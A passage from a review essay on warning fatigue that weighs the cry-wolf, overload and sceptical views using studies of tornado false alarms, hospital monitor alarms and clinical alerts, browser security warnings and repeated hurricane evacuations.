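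A false-alarm ratio of 75% is not a good reason to ignore the warnings. Suppose a tornado that touches down has a 1% chance of hitting a particular house in the warned area. The chance of a hit on that house after a warning is then 0.25%. If half an hour in the basement costs a family the equivalent of $10, sheltering is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than $4,000 in a hit. At a false-alarm ratio of 90%, that figure would be $10,000. Most people would pay far more than either amount to protect their family from a tornado that was about to hit their house.

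So if people followed the decision rule, ordinary differences in the false-alarm ratio would hardly affect how many of them sheltered. People in mobile homes might be an exception, because they have to go elsewhere to shelter, which is a greater burden. If false alarms discourage many other people from sheltering, those people are probably discounting the warnings too much.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for such an effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios, using a regression to control for factors such as tornado strength. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held for ratios calculated over larger or smaller areas and longer or shorter periods.

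This is a large effect on an important outcome, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone sheltered. Forecasters may issue more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to detect, and residents there may also get poorer information about real tornadoes. The regression can control only for differences the researchers measured.

Cutting false alarms can also mean shorter notice. The Weather Service's average lead time, the interval between a warning and the tornado, fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015 as the agency concentrated on reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange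 for better detection, or the reverse.

### What people did, and what they believed

Three surveys came closer to measuring how individuals respond. They were by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, and Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?* Their results conflict:

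| Survey | Where the actual record was worse | Where people believed the record was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear difference in action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People perceived more errors | Less trust, and so less willingness to act |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear difference in action | Slightly more protective action |

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's actual false-alarm ratio was, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

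Those differences are substantial, but the data come from few places. Everyone in a county has the same actual ratio, so the 804 interviews supply at most 17 values of it, and anything else that differed between the 17 events could have affected the result. Only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. By the model's estimate, lacking a family emergency plan also lowered the odds of acting as much as a 38-point increase in the false-alarm ratio did.

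Ripberger and colleagues asked people in a large regional survey how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Those who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The researchers also compared the answers with official archives and found that these perceptions partly reflected the system's actual record. These results fit the cry-wolf effect, but people may not do in a real storm what they say they would do in a survey.

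Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states in 2016. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure in their counties averaged about 87%. Their estimates had practically no correlation with the actual figures. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county reliably predicted whether people reported taking action during a past tornado. The result for the number of warnings also counts against the idea that repetition alone had made these people less responsive.

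Surprisingly, people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted. A perceived false alarm ratio ten points higher went with about 8% higher odds of having acted. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke's 2017 survey of Nebraska undergraduates found the opposite.

### Why actual and perceived ratios give different results

Residents have little chance to learn the official ratio. Trainor and colleagues point out that the Weather Service does not routinely tell the public when a warning was false. The counties in Lim and colleagues' survey averaged about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, so a resident would have had to remember two or three a year and find out what followed each.

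People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked, 41% described it as a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, 35% as a warning with no good reason behind it, and 7% as a siren test or malfunction. Someone who counts only groundless warnings might not count a warning about a tornado that weakened before it arrived, though officially it could be a false alarm.

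A county's ratio can also differ from what its residents experience. If a tornado touches down in a field 15 miles away, the official record shows a hit, but a resident who spent half an hour in the basement may have seen only rain. *The Problem of False Alarms* (Schneier, 2012) quotes Smith's argument that, before the 2011 tornado that killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, false alarms had trained residents not to act on warnings. Smith also notes that sirens sometimes sound across a whole county for a warning that covers a small part of it. Such false alarms could well have made Joplin's residents slower to shelter, but the deaths alone do not establish that they did.

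When people say how common false alarms are, they may be reporting their attitudes more than their memories. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of their county's actual record. Lim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how common people thought false alarms were and how accurate they thought alerts were, although the two should have had a strong negative correlation. People who thought alerts were accurate were more likely to act, and so were people who thought false alarms were common. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely remember more false alarms and also take more precautions.

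The actual ratio could still affect people who never try to estimate it. Someone who has gone to the basement three times for nothing may be slower to go a fourth time, even without having counted. That would explain why Trainor and colleagues found a link between action and the actual ratio but not the perceived one, though not why Lim and colleagues found no link with the actual ratio.

The survey's null result may partly reflect a crude measure. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. With only a dozen or so warnings per county, chance could easily shift a county's false-alarm ratio by ten points. Respondents were also recalling storms that might have happened years earlier. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a false-alarm effect than the size of the survey suggests.

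Still, their respondents did not react to false alarms as the fable would suggest. When a warning proved false, they reported much more relief than while it was in force, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said it made them more critical of those warnings. As a reason for not acting in a past storm, 1,341 people said they had not believed the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Another 868 said previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, which could include experience of false alarms.

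People may also fail to shelter because they have nowhere safe to go. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in 2017. The Weather Service issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the south of the state that day, yet the survivors followed the threat closely and tried to respond. Those who died may have behaved differently. But most of the deaths were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. For a family with no shelter within reach, *L* in the decision rule is small, because heeding the warning would prevent little of the loss. They might stay where they are even if they fully believe the warning.

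## The view that too many warnings compete for limited attention

On the overload view, people miss or dismiss warnings because they can take in and act on only so many at a time. Each warning takes time and concentration away from other warnings and from the work it interrupts. For example, a nurse may believe an alarm and want to answer it, but be busy giving another patient an injection.

If overload causes warning fatigue, people's response should depend on how many warnings arrive together and what else they have to do. The number of warnings they have had over the years should matter little. Their response should also recover as soon as the load falls, without a rest or a run of correct warnings.

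Suppose a nurse has time to check ten alarms an hour and cannot tell in advance which ones matter. The nurse will reach every emergency if ten alarms arrive in an hour, but only about a quarter of the emergencies if 40 do, even if the nurse is attentive and trusts the alarms. A nurse who can recognise urgent alarms by their sound, or from knowing the patient, may still reach nearly all the emergencies. The harm from overload therefore depends on how well people can sort warnings without checking each one.

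### How many alarms hospitals produce

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in UCSF's intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from one of them about every four minutes. If each took two minutes to check, answering them all would take about half the shift.

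In this study, 88.8% of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms were false. One patient produced almost half of the alarms, but at least 79% of the others were also false, so the high rate wasn't due to that patient alone.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Drew and colleagues judged 502 true, but 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients died. To catch these 12, staff had to pick out about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320.

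Poor settings made the load worse. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a pulse of about 130 to 135, just above the monitor's limit of 130. Over six days the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but nobody did. Staff who are busy answering alarms may not have time to adjust the settings that cause them.

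Hospitals also find it easier to add alerts than to remove them. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the staff who manage a hospital's electronic alerts acknowledged there were too many but rarely changed or retired one. The hospital counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, regardless of whether doctors accepted it or patients did better.

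Wearable monitors can add to the number of alerts hospital staff receive. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of these alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found mainly positive effects and four found mixed effects. Large numbers of false alerts and alerts that required no action added to staff's workload, and some staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

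### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned them about alarm fatigue in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, in which 80 patients died and 13 suffered a permanent loss of function. It called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, and described fatigued staff as desensitised to the sounds and overwhelmed by information.

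Those 80 deaths don't show how many people died because of alarm fatigue, or how often alarms contribute to deaths. Most reports from hospitals are voluntary, and the Joint Commission says its database contains only a small proportion of incidents. It gives no figure for fatigue but does count other contributing factors, and a single incident could involve several. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36 incidents, the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be in 25, and its settings were wrong in 21. Fatigue may explain why staff turned some alarms off, but it can't explain why others were missing or inaudible.

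The Joint Commission describes the case of a 60-year-old man who was in intensive care after a falling branch injured his head. His heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, which set off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later. The nurses might have been too busy to respond sooner, but they might also have habituated to the sound or assumed the alarms were false.

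### Two studies that filmed nurses

A better test is to count the alarms a nurse has just had and time the response to the next one. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, did this at a children's hospital, using up to six small cameras in each patient's room. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, and observed 5,070 alarms. Reviewers watched the recordings to decide which alarms led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 13% in intensive care and 1% on the ward met that standard.

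The researchers timed how long it took the nurse to enter the room or look in through a window or door. They included only potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The table covers 647 of these, with times in minutes:

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Modelled response time | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
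| Ward | Under 30 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30 to 79 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |
| Intensive care | Under 30 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30 to 79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 28.4 |

The modelled response time doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care, but the typical observed response on the ward hardly changed. Nurses there answered half the alarms within 8.3 minutes after 80 or more earlier alarms, slightly faster than after fewer than 30. The slowdown came from a quarter of the alarms in the 80-or-more group, which went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. That group contained only 58 alarms, and one or two unusual patients could account for most of them.

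The results also fit the cry-wolf effect at least as well as overload, because a nurse who has heard dozens of useless alarms from one child has good reason to expect the next to be useless too. Bonafide and colleagues counted only nonactionable alarms from the same patient, but if nurses were simply short of time, alarms from their other patients should have slowed them just as much. Slow responses could also have caused some of the alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting off the alarm until somebody fixes it. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were.

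Bonafide and colleagues made these adjustments in a larger 2017 study of 38 nurses and 100 patients. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about 1 in 235. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. With 38 nurses, the study could have missed a small effect, but the earlier result now seems more likely to reflect differences between patients or nurses than an effect of recent alarms.

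Other results do suggest that workload matters. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two, and that nurses became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. Both findings fit the overload view, but a patient with their own nurse is probably sicker, and a nurse can be tired by the end of a shift for reasons unrelated to alarms.

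Nurses in their first year responded to alarms in 4.4 minutes, half the time that more experienced nurses took. Overload doesn't easily explain this difference, because new nurses have had less practice at sorting alarms and should be easier to overload. Better explanations are that experienced nurses have become habituated to alarms, have learned to distrust them, or are better at recognising which ones can wait.

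Nurses did sort alarms by urgency. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes. They were about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, or was under the hospital's complex care service. They were also faster if no family member was in the room, perhaps because a parent who was there would call for help. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use such cues to judge quickly whether an alarm could signal a life-threatening problem.

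These judgements seem to have been good, since nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes this as evidence that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. But the average comes from 50 alarms at most. If the researchers used their 2015 definition of actionable alarms, a fast response could also cause an alarm to be counted as actionable, because a nurse who arrives at once may treat a problem that would have passed in five minutes. The 2015 definition partly reduces this problem by including alarms that should have led to treatment but did not.

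### Which alarms wait when staff are busy

Nurses in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit also chose which alarms to answer. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports 5,967 critical alarms during 2,369 hours of monitoring ten infants in private rooms. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms.

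Most of the other 74% probably did not signal continuing emergencies, because the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and ended before a nurse could have walked to the room. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses. Most of the 56 nurses surveyed on the unit considered critical alarms clinically relevant, and they did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Nurses carried devices that displayed each alarm, and they used the display and the infant's history to decide whether to go.

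In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments to measure how response varied with the number of alarms. At the urban and academic hospitals, there was an alarm every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds.

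An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the typical confirmation time for high-severity alarms, while only 4.8 extra alarms an hour added a second for low-severity ones. If the relationship is roughly linear, doubling the rate from 120 to 240 an hour would add about one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. This pattern is consistent with staff being short of time and letting less urgent alarms wait. It is some of the clearest evidence that load slows response, but the delay is small for high-severity alarms, where it would matter most. Staff can also confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so these times may underestimate how long patients waited.

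### A test of overload against desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested the overload view against the view that alerts lose force through repeated exposure, which they call desensitisation. They used records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City: 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training, who can prescribe). From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

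Ancker and colleagues expected that, if overload was to blame, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. They measured the amount of work by patients and visits per year, and its complexity by alerts per visit and the number of illnesses patients had. They could not feasibly check more than a million alerts by hand, so as a stand-in for uninformative alerts they used repeats, which were alerts that a clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year.

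If desensitisation was to blame, they expected clinicians to accept a new alert most often in its first months and less often later.

The table compares the share of reminders accepted by clinicians above and below the median on each measure, before any statistical adjustment:

| Measure | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |
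| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Patients' illnesses | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Drug alerts per visit | 22.7% | 19.8% |

The amount of work made practically no difference to how often reminders were accepted. After adjustment for the other measures, each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. The effect of patients' illnesses fell just short of statistical significance.

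If the 30% figure reflects cause and effect, sending more reminders can mean that clinicians accept fewer in total. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them. With *n* reminders per visit, the number accepted per visit would be

*n* × 0.20 × 0.70^(*n* − 3).

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Reminders accepted in 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
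| 1 | 41% | 41 |
| 2 | 29% | 57 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 10% | 49 |
| 6 | 7% | 41 |

A clinician would accept the most reminders in total when shown three, and would accept no more from six than from one. A hospital that added a fourth reminder would therefore deliver less of the recommended care overall, unless the new reminder was more valuable than the ones it displaced.

However, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, and the adjusted acceptance rate almost doubled with each extra drug alert. If messages of every kind competed for attention, the rate should have fallen. Ancker and colleagues suggest that something they did not measure, such as how many medicines patients took, could explain the increase.

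The drug alerts themselves provided little evidence about overload. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them (0.9% among nurse practitioners and 0.2% among doctors), so a heavier load could hardly have reduced the rate further.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues needed new reminders that had run for at least six months and reached enough clinicians. Only six qualified, with data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

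### What the test can and cannot rule out

Ancker and colleagues' results count against one version of the desensitisation view, in which clinicians respond well to a new reminder and then steadily less over several months. Six reminders is a small sample, but a large and general decline should have appeared in more than one of them.

The researchers calculated acceptance month by month, so they could have missed a faster decline. Habituation is often steepest over the first few showings. A clinician could have read a reminder carefully twice and then stopped, all within the first week.

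The clinicians may also have habituated before the new reminders appeared. They typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the Batman experiment suggests that people can tune out a new message because it looks like old ones. If the clinicians had already habituated, their acceptance of a new reminder would start low and stay low, so the study would find no decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy exposure could have hidden further effects of both desensitisation and overload.

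The lack of an effect from patient volume is also weak evidence. Overload depends on how much a clinician has to do when a warning appears, and the records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions. A clinician with few visits a year might work one frantic day a week, while another with many might have a steady, manageable schedule.

The positive findings could also have other explanations, because the researchers compared different clinicians. They did not show that the same clinician accepted fewer reminders during visits that produced more of them. Ignoring reminders may also have led clinicians to receive more of them. If a doctor dismisses a reminder about a blood test without ordering the test, the reminder may well return at the next visit. This would raise both the number of reminders the doctor receives per visit and the share that are repeats, even if the doctor had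 never been overloaded.

Repeated alerts are a particularly poor way to tell the theories apart, because clinicians may dismiss them out of busyness, habituation, or having learned that repeats are useless. Ancker and colleagues treat uninformative alerts as part of overload, so their test cannot separate overload from the cry-wolf effect. They suggest that clinicians might be matching their response rate to how often alerts prove useful.

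Clinicians may also have had nothing new to consider. Once they had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has no reason to decide again every month, though clinicians could also have been dismissing the repeats without reading them.

Other research on the number of alerts is divided. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential 2006 review and a 2014 study that both found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. But they also cite research on alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, in which expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides. These were associated only with the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence for overload than most override rates, because it concerns warnings that doctors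 should have heeded and alerts that competed directly with them for doctors' attention.

### An alert that lost force over 36 weeks

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that doctors gradually became less likely to respond to alerts. For 36 weeks, 178 doctors received alerts when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% per period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

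Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate fell by 2.7% a week, but according to Health Data Management's *Study*, it fell by that much every two weeks. The slower decline fits the data better. Starting from 50%, the response rate after 36 weeks would have been about 19% with a weekly fall of 2.7%, or about 31% with the same fall every two weeks. It was actually 35%, because the decline levelled off.

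Habituation would produce this pattern of a decline followed by a plateau, and it is the best clinical evidence against Ancker and colleagues' conclusion. But the alert asked doctors to help with research rather than warning them of danger. A doctor could ignore it without harming the patient, so interest may have faded faster than it would for a safety alert.

The decline may also have had little to do with attention. The share of alerts that led doctors to refer a patient to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Doctors may have referred their most suitable patients first, so that later alerts were mainly about people who were unsuitable or had already declined. The random assignment of doctors to the alerts does not help to explain this change over time, because as the weeks passed all of them had seen more alerts and had fewer new patients to refer.

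### How staff describe overload

In recent surveys, staff report that alarms compete for their attention, but they do not report that working more days leaves them more fatigued. Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira surveyed 92 nurses and nursing technicians at a hospital in Brazil for *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026). More than half of each group said alarms competed with noise from other equipment.

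*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports on a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month were not significantly more fatigued than those who worked fewer. If fatigue built up with total exposure, we would expect the nurses who worked more to be more fatigued, whereas overload depends on how busy each shift is. But with only 70 nurses rating their own fatigue, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

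For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, whose accounts support more than one theory. Some described time pressure and too much information, as the overload view would predict. They often dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' records appeared at that point, so bad timing may have contributed to their low acceptance rates.

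Other doctors described something closer to habituation. They read an alert carefully at first, but later recognised it by its title or colour and clicked it away. Making a mistake or changing jobs could restore their attention, but it tended to fade again. One said that after a long time without a problem, "your brain kind of becomes complacent again".

Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts at a glance did not feel fatigued by them. Other doctors felt fatigued because they spent time and effort interpreting each alert and deciding what to do. A hospital that looked only at override rates could therefore overlook the doctors working hardest to heed its alerts.

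## The view that warning fatigue is overstated

Sceptics accept that people dismiss a lot of warnings. But they argue that most people still heed warnings about serious dangers, and that those who ignore them usually have reasons unrelated to how many warnings they have had. If the sceptics are right, people's response should depend mainly on what a warning is about and whether they believe it.

The popular view is that people do tire of repeated warnings. WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026), a news report from Orlando, describes mental health experts' concern that repeated storms exhaust some Floridians until they ignore evacuation orders. Security experts have long had a similar worry about computer users. The sceptics' best evidence comes from these same two fields, hurricane evacuation and computer security.

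### What users did with 25 million browser warnings

Early laboratory studies of browser warnings were discouraging. In one from 2006, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one could later tell the researchers what it had said. But people may take less care in a laboratory than at home. In a later study, 80% of participants using Firefox clicked through a warning on their bank's website. When the researchers asked participants why, 46% said they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task.

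Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by using data that Chrome and Firefox collect from consenting users during ordinary browsing. Their data covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. Besides phishing and certificate warnings, they included malware warnings, which appear when a website may infect the user's computer. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through:

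| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost never false, so ideally nobody would have clicked through them. Users heeded 77% to 93% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have stopped paying attention to security warnings in general.

These rates do not show whether people's responses declined, because Akhawe and Felt could not follow individual users over time. Someone might heed their first malware warning and dismiss their tenth, though few users would have seen ten during the study. Chrome recorded about 6 million malware warnings on 2.1 million installations in five weeks, or about three for each installation that displayed any. The low rates are therefore good evidence that people heed a warning they see occasionally, but not that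 they would heed one that appears every day.

The rates also changed faster than fatigue can easily explain. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) found that the share of malware warnings that Chrome users ignored varied from day to day between 10% and 27% in a single month. Habituation among millions of people is unlikely to develop and fade that quickly.

Familiarity with the website mattered more. In a sample of 3.9 million malware warnings from early 2014, users ignored 25.4% of those about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about sites new to them. When Almuhimedi and colleagues asked 1,397 people online about imaginary warnings, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They were too confident, since criminals do infect reputable sites, but they were making a judgement about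 the site.

Familiarity does not explain all of the variation. Users did not ignore a higher share of warnings overall on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar to them. On one day in February 2013, a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News, and the share of warnings that users ignored fell from about 15% to 8%. News reports had advised people to heed the warnings, which may explain the drop.

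### Why certificate warnings did worse

Repetition alone does not seem to explain what looks like the strongest evidence against the sceptics, that Chrome users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings but only 23% of malware warnings. Chrome recorded 16.7 million certificate warnings on 4.5 million installations, or just under four each, compared with about three for malware. Unless a few users saw a great many warnings, this difference seems too small to explain the gap in click-through rates.

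A better explanation may be that certificate warnings were often false, as Herley had argued. Earlier researchers had found that badly configured servers triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure websites. Akhawe and Felt could not tell which warnings in their data were false, so nobody knows how many users were wrong to click through.

Chrome's click-through rate was also 37 points higher than Firefox's, even though both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. Part of the gap may exist because Firefox, by default, stored an exception when a user accepted a faulty certificate and did not warn them about it again, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine in ten,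 or 90%.

The same arithmetic could account for the whole gap. Suppose users encounter 100 faulty sites, leave 67 and accept 33, which matches Firefox's rate. If they visit each accepted site five times, Chrome will display 232 warnings and users will click through 165 of them, a rate of 71%. Users of the two browsers could therefore have made the same decisions about which sites to trust. Akhawe and Felt did not measure how often people returned to faulty sites, so this is only a possibility.

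Other differences probably contributed too. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter. These non-bypassable warnings made up 20% of Chrome's total, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and the rates in the table exclude them. If users would always have heeded them, leaving them out could explain up to 15 points of the gap. The warnings' appearance also played a part. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed Firefox's warning inside Chrome. Fewer users clicked through it than through Chrome's own warning, though still more than in Firefox itself. Google has since redesigned Chrome's warning, so the 70% figure is out of date.

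Akhawe and Felt did find some signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, meaning the browser did not recognise the organisation vouching for the site. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, typically in about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through only 57% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates, and typically took about 2.7 seconds.

Yet Akhawe and Felt also cite the difference between 82% and 57% as evidence that users pay attention, because someone who never read the warnings would treat both errors alike. Both interpretations could be partly right, since a user might recognise the common warning at a glance and read the rare one. The difference may also arise because a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked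 the day before.

### Asking users why

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored real warnings as they encountered them. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions, and concluded that designers would have to correct a range of smaller misunderstandings.

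This is the most direct evidence for the sceptics, because it concerns real warnings and recent decisions. However, people cannot report that they have stopped noticing a warning. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 47% of the users who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. If a researcher had asked them why, many could have given a sensible reason that they had not thought of at the time. The students in the three-week phone experiment still rated risky permissions as very concerning after they had begun installing many of the apps that requested them. Habituation could also be one of several common causes without being the dominant one.

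Users' behavior provides some evidence that they deliberate. To get past Firefox's certificate warning, they had to open a second box and confirm their choice. They backed out 15% of the time. In 21% of cases, they unticked the option to store the exception permanently, which suggests they were still wary of the site. People clicking blindly would have been unlikely to do either, though most users accepted the default.

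### Two hurricanes in one year

In 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports the results of Dow and Susan Cutter's survey of coastal residents, conducted within two weeks of Fran. For the South Carolina results, researchers interviewed 271 people outside shops in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

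More people left for the second storm, Fran (60%), than for the first, Bertha (42%), whereas fewer should have left if the first unnecessary evacuation had put many people off. Dow also reports that 76% did the same thing both times. If everyone answered about both storms, these figures imply that about 39% left twice, 21% left only for Fran and 3%, or about eight people, left only for Bertha. Anyone whom the first evacuation discouraged from leaving again would be in that last group.

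This is an impressive result for the sceptics, but Fran was the stronger storm, so perhaps 70% would have left for it if Bertha had never happened. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, a doctoral thesis on Australian bushfires, objects that Dow and Cutter had no measurements from before the first hurricane. One false alarm is also a weak test of what happens after many. The sceptics' case is slightly helped by the fact that 76% of residents had faced a hurricane threat before, and this experience did not distinguish those who left from those who stayed.

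Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it would depend and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no mentioned false alarms, and more thought their home was as safe as anywhere else. Most of them (81%) had not left for either storm, so a wasted trip that year cannot have put those people off. Like the answers about a hypothetical warning in the tornado survey, these are only stated intentions, and residents may well change their minds when they see the forecast.

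False alarms may have made officials somewhat less credible even if they did not stop people from evacuating. Dow reports that residents no longer considered official advice particularly reliable, and that 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Of those who said their next evacuation decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on an official order. Residents seem to have judged each storm for themselves by its strength and path, so they could have discounted the governor's orders and still left when the forecast looked bad.

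### Is the cry-wolf effect a myth?

Some disaster sociologists go further and call the cry-wolf effect a myth. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, a review written with nuclear accidents in mind, Mileti and Peek (2000) count the idea that false alarms are a problem as a popular misconception. They argue that officials can preserve trust by explaining why an alarm was false, and that an explained false alarm can even leave people better prepared for the next warning.

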